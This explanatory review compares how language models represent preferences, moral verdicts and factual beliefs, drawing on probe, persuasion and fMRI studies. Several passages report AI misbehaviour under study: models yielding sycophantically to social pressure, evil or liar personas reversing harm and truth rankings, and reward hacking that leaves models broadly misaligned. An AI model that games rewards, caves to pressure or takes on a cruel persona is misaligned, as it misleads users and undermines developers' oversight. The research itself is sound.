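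The probe also scored harmful tasks lower than benign ones. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics and filled in a reply that carried out each one. Under the default assistant persona, the harmful member of each pair scored 4.52 lower on average in Gemma. When they had the model play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, the harmful member scored 1.15 higher. Another character, Aura, who claims to have subjective experience, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so adopting a persona is not enough to reverse the ranking. The text encoder's probe still scored harmful replies lower under the evil persona, by 1.01 compared with 3.23 under the assistant, so the words of the prompt alone were not enough to produce the reversal either.

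The harm ranking reversed only in Gemma, and only with activations taken from the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but kept its sign.

Telling the model to lie had a comparable effect on truth scores. Under a prompt describing a compulsive liar who is disgusted by accuracy, Gemma's gap between true and false claims at the end of the user's message went from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations. The Aura persona reduced the gap but did not reverse it. The changes were smaller in Qwen. On political claims, Qwen showed the clearer effect: partisan personas cleanly reversed its scores, while Gemma's shifted unevenly between the Democrat and Republican personas.

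Under the liar prompt, the probe separated true claims from false ones about as sharply as before, but with the order reversed (a gap of −1.84, compared with +1.9). If the prompt had stopped Gemma from distinguishing the two, the gap would have closed.

The comparison with the text encoder weakens the truth results, though. A probe on the encoder separated true from false claims about as well as the preference vector did, and its scores also reversed when the prompt called for lies. The encoder does no tasks and makes no choices, so such scores need not come from a chatbot's preferences. Only the harm reversal in Gemma went beyond the encoder's results.

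### One direction for several personas

The preference vector appears to encode more than what the assistant likes, because it also partly predicts what an evil character likes. In Gemma, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. The assistant's probe, applied to activations recorded under the evil persona, still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243, which is weak but has the right sign. Across seven personas, including a mathematician, a contrarian and a slacker, every probe predicted every other persona's utilities better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain.

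Steering carried over more completely. Adding and subtracting the assistant's direction moved choices from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average across six personas. When Gilg and colleagues added the direction while asking open-ended questions about the persona itself, the evil persona's evil rating rose from 3.14 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1, while the assistant's stayed at 1. The direction therefore has no fixed moral content, and adding it strengthens whatever the current character favours.

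Personas share the preference representation only partly. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one persona and applied it to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at only 0.43 with the second's. They also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, so that the character was in the weights as well as the prompt. Probes then failed to transfer between the sadist and the default assistant in either direction, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but they later concluded only that some preference information transfers.

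*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similarly mixed result when it compared the values a model expresses by default with those a prompt tells it to express. The default and prompted directions for the same value had a positive cosine similarity, and some units served both kinds of expression while others served only one. A persona in the prompt thus seems to use some of the mechanisms behind the model's default values along with others.

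### Why a preference direction would track truth

The simplest explanation is that the assistant prefers saying true things. Developers reward accurate answers in post-training, and half of the truth test consisted of requests to say a particular claim, so saying a falsehood was itself an unattractive task. The score of a claim would then be roughly

score = a × t

where t is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and a is the current character's attitude to saying true things, positive for the assistant and negative for the compulsive liar. This predicts the reversal under the liar prompt. It also requires the model to have t from somewhere other than the preference vector, because a liar has to know which claims are true in order to avoid them. Belief would then be an input to preference, and the two would remain separate. A researcher could test this with claims that the model reads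 in a document and that no one asks it to say. If the explanation is right, the gap between true and false claims should be much smaller there.

The probe might instead have found a general axis running from bad to good, on which truth, harmlessness and pleasant tasks all score high. The Valence-Assent Axis that Lu and colleagues described suggests this, as does Cho and colleagues' finding that moral, grammatical and economic value are entangled. But the liar and evil personas rule out a fixed standard of goodness, so "good" would have to mean good by the current character's standards. That is hard to distinguish from what the character prefers. The slacker persona might help, since a lazy person can admit that a difficult proof is more worthwhile than a one-line summary and still choose the summary. Asking that persona both to rate how worthwhile each task is and to choose between tasks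 would show whether the probe follows its ratings or its choices.

A more radical possibility is that taking a claim to be true and favouring it are the same state inside the model. *The Value Axis* (2026) offers some support. It describes a direction that encodes whether a model is on the right track, which sounds closer to confidence than to liking. The study trained 50 models to pick a particular word over several others. After training, that word scored highest on this direction in 36.2% of trials, up from 21% (roughly chance). Training a preference therefore modestly raised a signal related to confidence.

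The liar persona is evidence against a completely shared representation of preference and belief. If favouring a claim and believing it were the same state, Gemma playing a liar would no longer have a record of which claims were false, so it could not reliably pick them out. Another study of the same Gemma model found evidence that such a record exists.

### Factual representations that change with the role

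In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and found a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a couple of examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the incorrect answers now scored higher than the correct ones. A direction for ethics, found the same way using questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

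Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these directions tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, so they used questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts to find a new factuality direction that had to work under both. Gemma therefore has a representation of factual truth that keeps its sign when the expected answer reverses, while a liar prompt reverses the preference vector in the same model. No one has measured both directions under the same prompts, but this contrast is good evidence that they are not identical.

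Even the improved factuality direction was not stable in longer conversations. Gemma discussed its own consciousness in one conversation, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly before and after each conversation.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
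|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The internal scores followed the same pattern. Scores for general facts barely moved, while scores for questions on the topic of the conversation reversed, so that wrong answers scored as factual. This happened even though Gemma had not written the conversations and Lampinen and colleagues had only replayed them. A steering direction that normally pushed the model towards "yes" also pushed it towards "no" after the chakras conversation.

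Lampinen and colleagues attribute these changes to role-play, not to a change in what the model knows. In a script where two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, the factuality scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Gemma's scores hardly moved when the researchers replayed a conversation in which the user asks for, and gets, a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, presumably because no one in the conversation claimed the story was true. Adding an exchange in which the model criticises its own earlier claims about chakras partly reversed the change in scores.

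This is a problem for using persona-dependence to tell desires from beliefs. If adopting a persona can reverse what the model represents as true, a moral direction that changes with the persona might still encode something like a belief of the character.

The results from Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that factual representations are harder to move than this. In-character training moved a character's false beliefs by only 0.05. They also tried a more thorough method on Llama 3.3, which trains a written statement of the character's outlook into the weights. It shifted the beliefs by 0.124, and the model defended them against a challenge 62% of the time, compared with 14% after the simpler training. The amount of movement therefore depends on how deeply the model takes on the role. It may also depend on how secure the belief was, since the questions that reversed in Gemma were ones it had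 answered less reliably before any conversation.

Persona-dependence can still be useful evidence if researchers check what kind of prompt causes the change. Prompts that change only a taste, such as the one about cheese, move the preference vector. A prompt that sets a character in 1882 removes information about DNA without adding a taste. A desire-like direction should respond mainly to changes in taste and a belief-like direction mainly to changes in information, so a test should try both kinds of prompt on both directions in the same model. Neither Gilg and colleagues nor Lampinen and colleagues made this comparison.

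Lampinen and colleagues repaired their factuality direction but not their ethics direction, so the ethics direction's reversal on opposite day may reflect only the answers the prompt called for. A researcher could find a new ethics direction using both ordinary and opposite-day questions, then measure it in Gemma under the evil persona. If the new direction still marked cruelty as wrong while the preference vector ranked harmful tasks above benign ones, the model would be representing harmful acts as wrong and favouring them anyway. If both reversed, its moral verdicts would look much more like preferences.

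## Comparing how moral and factual answers respond to argument

Assigning a model a role in the prompt can reverse its factual scores as well as its preferences, so a changed answer does not by itself show whether a belief or a preference produced it. The cause of the change is more informative. If moral judgments work like factual beliefs, good reasons should change both moral and factual answers more than bad reasons do, and the model should give up confident answers less easily than doubtful ones. If moral judgments work like preferences, reasons should change them mainly by appealing to something else the model favours.

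### Pressure, evidence and argument

Suppose a model has said that it would be wrong to read a friend's diary. A user could reply "No, you're mistaken", which is pressure, because it gives no reason. The user could reply that the friend had asked for the diary to be read, which is evidence, because it adds a fact about the case. Or the user could point out that the model saw nothing wrong with reading a postcard left on the same table, and ask what the difference is. This is an argument, because it adds no new facts but connects the verdict to something the model already accepts.

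Beliefs should change in response to evidence and argument but largely not in response to pressure, while preferences can change in response to all three. New facts can change how attractive an option looks, and a sycophantic model may give way to pressure on any subject. Pressure is therefore the least useful of the three for telling beliefs from preferences, although researchers have studied it most.

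Expert opinion can act as either social pressure or evidence. If most astronomers say that a star is a binary, that is good evidence that it is. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral experts in the same sense, and a model that learned its morality from human writing may treat majority opinion as the best available evidence on moral questions. When a model adopts the majority view on a moral question, it may be yielding to pressure or updating a belief about what people think.

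### Compliance on facts and morals

The largest direct comparison is *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, in which Jihye Kim and Jeffrey Flanigan collected 972,000 answers from nine models, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The models answered 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from the ETHICS dataset, each with two options. They then saw each question again with a note saying that experts, or most respondents, had chosen a particular option. The notes varied in strength but never gave a reason.

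A helpful note favoured the answer that the benchmark counts as correct, and a misleading note favoured the other one. Compliance asymmetry compares their effects:

A = (share of wrong answers that a helpful note corrects) / (share of right answers that a misleading note overturns)

A value above 1 means the model changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. The table shows the averages for the strongest notes.

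| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers overturned | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Compliance asymmetry | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Each asymmetry is the average of the individual models' ratios. GPT-4o's ratio of 3.26 raises the factual average considerably, while three of the nine models have factual ratios below 1. Dividing the average factual rates instead gives a ratio of about 1.26.

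Kim and Flanigan conclude that the direction of social pressure affects whether models yield to it on factual questions, but not on moral ones. They suggest that models have a stable internal reference point for factual answers but not for moral answers. If so, this would be strong evidence that the two kinds of judgment work differently.

### Why the moral asymmetry came out at 1

The moral accuracy of 50.3% undermines that conclusion. The correct option was split evenly between A and B, so random guessing would have scored 50%.

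Both rates in the asymmetry involve the same note, which tells the model to switch to the other option. The note counts as misleading if the benchmark labels the model's first answer right, and as helpful if the benchmark labels it wrong.

Let b be the model's first answer and y the benchmark label. Let f be 1 if the model switches when a note favours the other option, and 0 if it does not. Suppose that y is A or B equally often and is statistically independent of b and f together. Whatever the model answers, and whether or not it would switch, the label then matches its answer half the time:

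P(b = y and f = 1) = ½ P(f = 1)

P(b = y) = ½

Dividing the first line by the second gives

P(f = 1 | b = y) = P(f = 1)

The same steps for b ≠ y give P(f = 1 | b ≠ y) = P(f = 1). The two rates are equal, so A = 1.

For example, suppose a model would change its answer to 370 of 1,000 questions, and someone tosses a coin to decide which answer to each question is correct. About 500 of the model's first answers will count as right and 500 as wrong, and it will abandon about 185 of each. Both rates are 37%, close to the published moral figures, whatever the model knows about morality.

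With balanced labels, chance accuracy means that the label is independent of the model's first answer. The label could still be linked to the model's willingness to switch, but only if its firmness carried information about the label while its answers carried none, which is unlikely. We should therefore expect an asymmetry close to 1 here, and it can't show that models stop distinguishing arguments for the right answer from arguments for the wrong one on moral questions.

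GPT-4o's chance-level accuracy on the moral items (48.6%) needs explaining, because even a program that ignored word order had done clearly better than chance on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Converting the items to a choice between A and B may have attached labels to the wrong options or left out information the models needed. A model that couldn't make sense of the items and always chose A would also score exactly 50%.

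### What the two checks rescue

Kim and Flanigan checked whether ambiguous questions explained their result by keeping only items on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. The models still abandoned more of their right answers on moral questions (34.3%) than on factual ones (28.2%), and the moral asymmetry was 0.94. But although the models agreed with one another, only 51% of their moral answers in this subset matched the labels (12,390 right and 11,892 wrong), which is about chance, so the derivation applies here too.

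Their other check compared answers by confidence, the probability that the model gave to its chosen option. It covered seven models.

| Confidence in the first answer | Right factual answers overturned | Right moral answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

Factual answers were less likely to switch when confidence was higher, but moral answers were not. This is the most interesting result in the study because wrong labels can't produce a relation between confidence and switching. The result is exploratory (p = 0.078 for the gap at high confidence). The check's reported results don't include how often confident wrong answers were corrected, so they don't show the direction of switching.

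The overall gap between how easily models change their moral and factual answers is smaller than the headline rates suggest. The 31.8% rate for facts covers only answers the models got right, which they change less often on average, while the moral rate covers what is in effect a random half of their answers. When the published rates are weighted by accuracy, a strong note against the model's first answer overturned about 34% of all factual answers and 37% of all moral ones. The moral rate was higher in seven of the nine models. The factual rate was much higher in the smallest Llama, and without that model the averages are about 29% for facts and 40% for morals.

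Most of these models give up moral answers more readily than factual ones when someone cites experts or a majority. This finding is uncertain if the items stopped making sense when they were converted, because the models' original answers may have been guesses. If only the labels are wrong, a researcher could correct them and recompute the difference from the existing responses.

In the study, having models reason for a sentence or two before answering raised the share of right answers overturned from 37.1% to 50.7% on moral questions and from 31.8% to 47.4% on factual ones. When GPT-4o could reason at length, expert notes overturned 56.0% of its right moral answers, compared with about 10% without reasoning. The models seem to have used the reasoning to find support for the option in the note.

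### Moral verdicts under written arguments

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts respond to reasons. Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and asked for a judgment on each from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). They then reminded each model of its answer and showed it a written argument for a position on the opposite side of the scale, between one and six points away.

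The models moved a larger share of the way towards nearby positions than distant ones. When the argument was for a position one or two points away, GPT-5.4 closed 47% of the gap on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 46%. When the position was four or more points away, they closed 13% and 12%. Older models mostly showed the same pattern, though DeepSeek-V3.2 moved more for distant positions. A separate model rated the arguments' persuasiveness without knowing the distances, and differences in persuasiveness explained little of the effect.

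People treat views far from their own in a similar way, but this pattern doesn't distinguish beliefs from preferences. Someone fairly sure that a bridge is 100 metres long should also give less weight to a claim of 900 metres than to a claim of 110.

Wang and Koch repeated the test with 17 factual questions on four of the models, and three showed no effect of distance. They conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment, but note that they had few factual questions. The comparison is also uneven because the factual questions had settled answers that all four models knew, while the dilemmas had none. The arguments on the factual questions were for falsehoods, so most of the models hardly moved at any distance. A fairer comparison would use open factual questions, such as whether dinosaurs were already in decline before the asteroid struck.

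The same study found that prompt changes containing no argument could also shift moral judgments. GPT-4o adopted a position 90% of the time when falsely told that the position was its own previous answer, but only 29% of the time when told that some people found it reasonable. Five newer models adopted the position between 12% and 42% of the time when given the same false claim about their previous answer. After adopting a planted position, seven of the eight models still favoured it in 26% to 47% of cases when given an argument for their original view.

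Longer exchanges produce larger shifts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions for up to ten rounds. They measured how often the models changed their stated positions and how often they changed the actions they took in a related task.

| Model | Stated position, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated position, after one-sided persuasion with information | Action, after the same persuasion |
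|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

Claude's actions changed more often than its stated positions, and the reverse was true of the other three models, so argument can affect a model's verdicts and its actions differently. The kind of persuasion made a fairly small difference. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases when the persuader used information and in 65.7% when it appealed to empathy. Geng and colleagues did not run the same debates on factual questions, so these shifts can't be compared with shifts in factual answers.

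*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 judge and debate 1,000 personal conflicts posted on Reddit. The models agreed at once on 66.1% of the conflicts and in later rounds on another 24.5%. The later agreement is not evidence that the better argument won, because either model may have just given way.

Training a model to argue better can make its moral verdicts more consistent without making them more independent of the user. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on dilemmas from classic novels, using the model's own judgments of which of its arguments were better. Those judgments agreed reasonably well with those of human raters. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of hard dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But the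 model sided with the narrator in both versions of a conflict almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%), and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often.

### Changing the case or only the framing

Some changes in a moral verdict are reasonable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which breaking a rule would help someone, such as killing a kidnapper to save hostages. Other versions made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced the strangers with the decision-maker's family. Most shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. People in a small survey shifted in the same direction but responded most to family ties, whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits.

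Responding to such details looks more like weighing considerations than giving in to pressure. But every variation favoured breaking the rule, so the study can't distinguish a model that weighs reasons from one that is more willing to act when a story is more dramatic. Variations that favoured keeping the rule would help distinguish the two.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) found that models blamed narrators of personal conflicts more when they criticised themselves, and that self-justification backfired. The models seem to have treated admissions as more credible than excuses, which is a sensible way to treat testimony about what happened. Verdicts that distributed the blame flipped 2.7 times as often as verdicts that concentrated it.

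A model that responds to reasons can look incoherent. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small models about four scenarios in several wordings and translated the answers into formal logic to find contradictions. The highest contradiction rate was 78%, for a scenario in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death, compared with an average of 25% for the same ethical approach. But the wordings also included different reasons. One included the claim that the lie broke a universal duty to tell the truth, and another the claim that telling the truth put a rule ahead of protecting a vulnerable person. A thoughtful person might answer those two prompts differently.

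Earlier work also found this kind of sensitivity. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Mougan and Pi prompted models to follow utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics and gave them a questionnaire on moral concerns. GPT-4o's answers changed considerably, especially under the utilitarian prompt, while Claude 3 Haiku's stayed much the same. Studies have found differences between models since the start of this research, so a single figure for "moral pliability" would hide much of the variation.

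### How implanted facts stand up to challenge

Good arguments do not always change a language model's factual beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. To test whether the model really believed the claim, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

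The model generally kept the implanted beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. Flagrant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were more fragile. When the false claim came only from a prompt, the model often abandoned it under challenge. In a test on a smaller reasoning model, reasoning for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference to implanted beliefs.

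A standard truth probe scored most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from real facts, still detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones.

Resistance to argument is weak evidence that a moral judgment is a preference, since a plainly factual belief about cakes can resist good arguments too. Resistance seems to depend on how the model acquired the belief and how well the belief fits with everything else the model knows. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reached a similar result with a single model trained to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions, it acted on 86% of new claims without citing the prompt as their source, up from 9% before training. But it gave up those claims under pushback more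 often than models each trained on one claim.

Slocum and colleagues did not test normative beliefs. The closest work is Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a training task to earn reward without doing what the developer intended. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it more favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned when they later learned to do it. Telling models during that later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the misalignment.

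Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning when they added a new association but were less effective when they had to override an old one. Slocum and colleagues found similar difficulty with facts that contradict basic knowledge. Both results may reflect how entrenched the old view was, whether that view was moral or factual. If so, moral beliefs implanted through documents may not be inherently shallower than factual ones.

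Researchers could test this directly by implanting new factual and moral claims about something obscure, for example that a certain lichen cures coughs and that picking it is wrong, using the same number of documents for each. *CounterMoral* (2026) provides examples for editing moral judgments, modeled on factual edits. One example changes what confessing to a mistake demonstrates from "accountability" to "self-incrimination". This changes how the confession is evaluated but doesn't clearly reverse a verdict on whether it is right or wrong, so researchers would need to add explicit verdicts before comparing moral and factual edits.

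### Arguments about morality itself

Some arguments challenge moral judgment as a whole. According to debunking arguments, we hold our moral views because of a process, such as evolution, that would have produced them whether or not they were true, so we have no good reason to trust them. Error theorists argue that all moral claims are false. Language models are an obvious target for debunking arguments because their moral verdicts come from training.

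Arguments that no moral belief is justified can help show whether a model's moral verdicts are beliefs. If its verdict that stealing is wrong is a belief, such an argument should count against it. If the verdict expresses a preference, the argument does not apply, much as a proof that chocolate has no objective tastiness need not stop anyone from liking chocolate.

No published study appears to have given language models arguments of this kind and measured whether their verdicts or behaviour changed. The closest work tests ordinary moral persuasion. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tests whether persuasion affects an AI agent's later behaviour, but its moral test used only one persona, one web-research task and two scenarios.

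The before-and-after design of Geng and colleagues could be adapted. A researcher would record a model's verdicts on uncontroversial acts, its answers to factual questions, and its choices in tasks where it could help with something wrong. The model would then read one of several texts of similar length:

- a debunking or error-theoretic argument about morality
- a version of that argument with a broken inference
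- a bare report that leading philosophers reject moral facts
- a parallel argument against some body of factual beliefs
- an unrelated philosophical essay

The sound and broken versions provide a better measure than compliance asymmetry, because they need no moral answer key:

sensitivity to argument = (verdict shift after the sound version) − (verdict shift after the broken version)

The same measure works for facts. The researcher should match moral and factual claims on the model's initial confidence and on how easily it gives them up when someone disagrees without giving an argument. Otherwise the comparison would again reflect the difference between open and settled questions.

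Tests need to ask about permissibility as well as wrongness to distinguish a changed view about stealing from acceptance of error theory. A model that comes to believe stealing is acceptable should reject "Stealing is wrong" and accept "Stealing is morally permissible". A model that accepts error theory should doubt both statements, at least if "permissible" also attributes a moral status.

The argument might weaken the model's moral verdicts without changing its behaviour. That would suggest that the behaviour depends on something other than moral beliefs, such as a preference or a trained refusal. It would not show that the model was insincere, because many error theorists still keep their promises. If the behaviour changed along with the verdicts, the verdicts would look like beliefs that guide action. If neither changed, the model might hold a preference that the argument can't change,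 or it might find the argument unconvincing. To tell these apart, the researcher could ask the model whether it accepts each premise and the inference, and check whether it does so while keeping its verdict.

Role-play is the main threat to the experiment, since a model may treat an essay on error theory as a request to speak like an error theorist. One control is to tell the model to play that part without giving it any argument. Another is to ask for the verdicts again after the model has done other work in the same conversation. Testing both a base model and its post-trained version would also help, because developers train assistants to keep their values when challenged, and that training could make a belief look like a preference.

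## Comparing the results with human brain studies

Neuroscientists have scanned people's brains while they judged moral, factual and other statements, and some of these experiments resemble the tests on language models.

### What brain imaging measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which rises in part of the brain a few seconds after neurons there become more active. The scanner records this signal in small blocks called voxels, often about 3 millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers then look for places where the average signal differs between two tasks. Such a difference rarely identifies a mental state, because most regions are involved in many mental states. The anterior insula, for instance, responds to tastes, pain and disgust, so activity there does not show that someone is disgusted. Harris, Kaplan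 and colleagues (2009), in *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, point out that researchers can reliably infer a mental state from activity in a region only if the region is selective for that state, and that very few regions are.

### Accepting and rejecting statements

*Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (Harris, Sheth and Cohen, 2007) reports the human experiment most like training one truth probe on several kinds of statement. The researchers scanned 14 adults as they read statements about mathematics, geography, word meanings, general facts, religion, ethics and their own lives, and pressed a button to mark each one true, false or undecidable. One of the mathematical statements was "62 can be evenly divided by 9" (reprinted in Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture*).

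When all seven kinds of statement were pooled, accepted statements produced a higher signal than rejected ones in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPFC), a region at the front of the brain closely linked to emotion and reward. The signal fell below baseline for both, but further for rejected statements. Rejected statements produced more signal in the anterior insula and several other areas, while undecidable statements produced more in the anterior cingulate cortex, which often responds to errors and conflict. Ethical and mathematical statements produced similar patterns. In UCLA Health's *Different areas of the brain respond to belief, uncertainty*, Harris suggests that accepting or rejecting a statement relies on "a more primitive process that may be content-neutral".

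The study sorted each statement by the participant's own verdict, so the researchers did not have to decide which moral claims are true. This makes it closer to Lu's judgment direction, which follows what a model endorses, than to a probe trained on correct answers.

Pooling has the same weakness here as in a probe trained on everything at once. Suppose that the signal in some region is

signal = K + aB

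where K depends on the kind of statement, a is +1 for an accepted statement and −1 for a rejected one, and B is the effect of acceptance. If each kind has equal numbers of accepted and rejected statements, K cancels and the difference between the two averages is 2B. But if B varies between kinds, the pooled difference reflects only its average. If acceptance had the full effect for six kinds and none for ethics, the pooled difference would still be six-sevenths of its full size.

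Harris and colleagues looked at ethical and mathematical statements separately. But each person judged only about 300 statements, or roughly 43 of each kind if the kinds were equally common, divided among three answers. With so little data, similar patterns for the two kinds can't rule out a moderate difference, and the researchers acknowledge that their method would miss any differences between types of belief. They also didn't run the equivalent of a transfer test, in which they would have trained a classifier on brain activity for accepted and rejected sums and tested it on ethical statements.

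The 2009 study had a stronger design because two groups gave opposite answers to the same sentences. Harris and colleagues scanned 15 committed Christians and 15 nonbelievers as they judged claims such as "The Biblical god is a myth" alongside ordinary facts. Accepted statements produced more signal in the VMPFC than rejected ones in both groups and for both kinds of statement, so the wording can't explain the effect. However, religious and ordinary statements produced different activity across much of the brain. A similar study of moral judgments could compare vegetarians with meat-eaters on the same claims about eating animals.

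Later researchers separated acceptance from certainty, which the 2007 study had confounded. In *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, Bruns, Scholz and colleagues (2025) had 27 people judge statements about themselves, someone close to them and Angela Merkel, and rate how certain they were. Participants were more certain of statements they called true (75%) than of those they called false (70%), so a signal for certainty could look like a signal for belief. An earlier study by the same laboratory, covering facts, politics, religion, conspiracy theories and superstition, found a similar VMPFC effect for acceptance, but its strongest effect was for uncertainty, in a different region. Neither study had a separate category for ethics, so neither tested the similarity between ethical and mathematical belief.

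Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, scanned 14 adults as they judged testable and non-testable claims, and found that the two types engaged partly different brain regions. Many moral claims are hard to test, which is a possible reason, unrelated to desire, to expect them to differ from geographical claims.

The VMPFC effect is open to the same doubt as the Valence-Assent Axis in language models. In the earlier study by Bruns's laboratory, the effect was stronger while people decided on their answer than while they read the statement. The region is also associated with reward, and Harris, Sheth and Cohen speculate that false propositions "might actually disgust us". The effect could therefore reflect belief, readiness to say "true" or a favourable reaction, and we can't tell which from the scans alone.

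### Whether moral claims resemble facts or preferences

Psychologists have also studied what kind of claim people think a moral statement makes. Children and adults judge moral violations, such as hitting another child, to be wrong everywhere, but breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to class, to be wrong only where a rule forbids them. Many psychologists concluded that people see morality as objective. Theriault, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Overlap in Behavioral and Neural Representations of Morals, Facts, and Preferences*, objected that earlier studies used few examples and typically used measures on which a more objective rating meant a less subjective one. They gave 68 people 72 statements and asked how much each was about facts, about morality and about preferences, on three separate scales from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ratings.

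| Kind of statement | About facts | About morality | About preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 5.46 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| Moral claims | 2.11 | 4.82 | 4.21 |
| Preferences | 1.57 | 1.21 | 5.68 |

People rated moral claims as much more like preferences than like facts. The result held for a second set of claims adapted from a standard moral questionnaire, though the main set left out controversial issues such as abortion. The wording of the question limits what we can conclude, because someone who thinks that "Stealing is wrong" describes what their society prefers would rate it as being about preferences and still think it could be true or false. Theriault and colleagues use "subjectivism" both for the view that personal beliefs determine whether moral claims are true and for the view that moral claims can't be true or false. Only the second is a form of non-cognitivism.

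The researchers then scanned 25 people as they read the same statements and rated their agreement. They focused on the theory of mind network, regions that are more active when people think about what others believe or want. Two of its regions, both in the medial prefrontal cortex, responded more to moral claims and preferences than to facts, with no significant difference between moral claims and preferences. No region responded more to both moral claims and facts than to preferences. The researchers also compared patterns of activity across voxels, ignoring the overall level. In three of the network's five regions, moral claims were easier to tell apart from facts than from preferences.

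This need not conflict with the earlier finding that ethical and mathematical belief look alike, because the two studies measured different parts of the signal. The earlier study compared accepted with rejected statements, which removes K and leaves B. This one compared kinds of statement, which leaves K and removes B if people accept each kind about equally often. A brain could mark acceptance in the same way for every kind of statement and still process moral claims more like preferences in other respects. In language models, probes that separate moral from neutral text measure something like K, while truth probes measure something like B. The failure to find a region shared by morals and facts is weak evidence that none exists, because the comparison would have missed any region that responded equally to all three kinds of statement.

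Theriault and colleagues attribute the overlap to thinking about minds. Each statement had a rating for how strongly it brought to mind someone's experiences, thoughts, beliefs or desires. After they controlled for this rating, moral claims and preferences no longer produced significantly more activity than facts in the regions where both had done so before. In the upper of the two medial regions, however, the estimate for moral claims fell only from 0.222 to 0.119, and the rating's own effect wasn't significant either (p = 0.12), so it is unclear whether thinking about minds explains the extra activity there.

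Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't imply that moral judgments are like desires. The task that located the network used stories about people with false beliefs, so the network responds to thoughts about beliefs as well as desires. Thoughts about beliefs can be factual claims about a mind, such as "My neighbour thinks it's Tuesday."

The brain results also differ from the ratings. People rated moral claims as less preference-like than preferences, but moral claims produced more activity than preferences in three regions of the network, including the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes on both sides. Theriault and colleagues had expected moral claims to fall between facts and preferences. They suggest that a moral claim reveals more about the speaker than a taste in ice cream does.

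### Why some moral claims seem more factual

People see some moral claims as more factual than others, and the main reason seems to be how many people agree with them. For *Theory of mind network activity is associated with metaethical judgment* (2020), Theriault, Waytz and colleagues collected new ratings from 49 people on scales from 1 to 7 and compared them with the 2017 scans. Moral claims that most people endorsed got higher ratings for being about facts than other moral claims.

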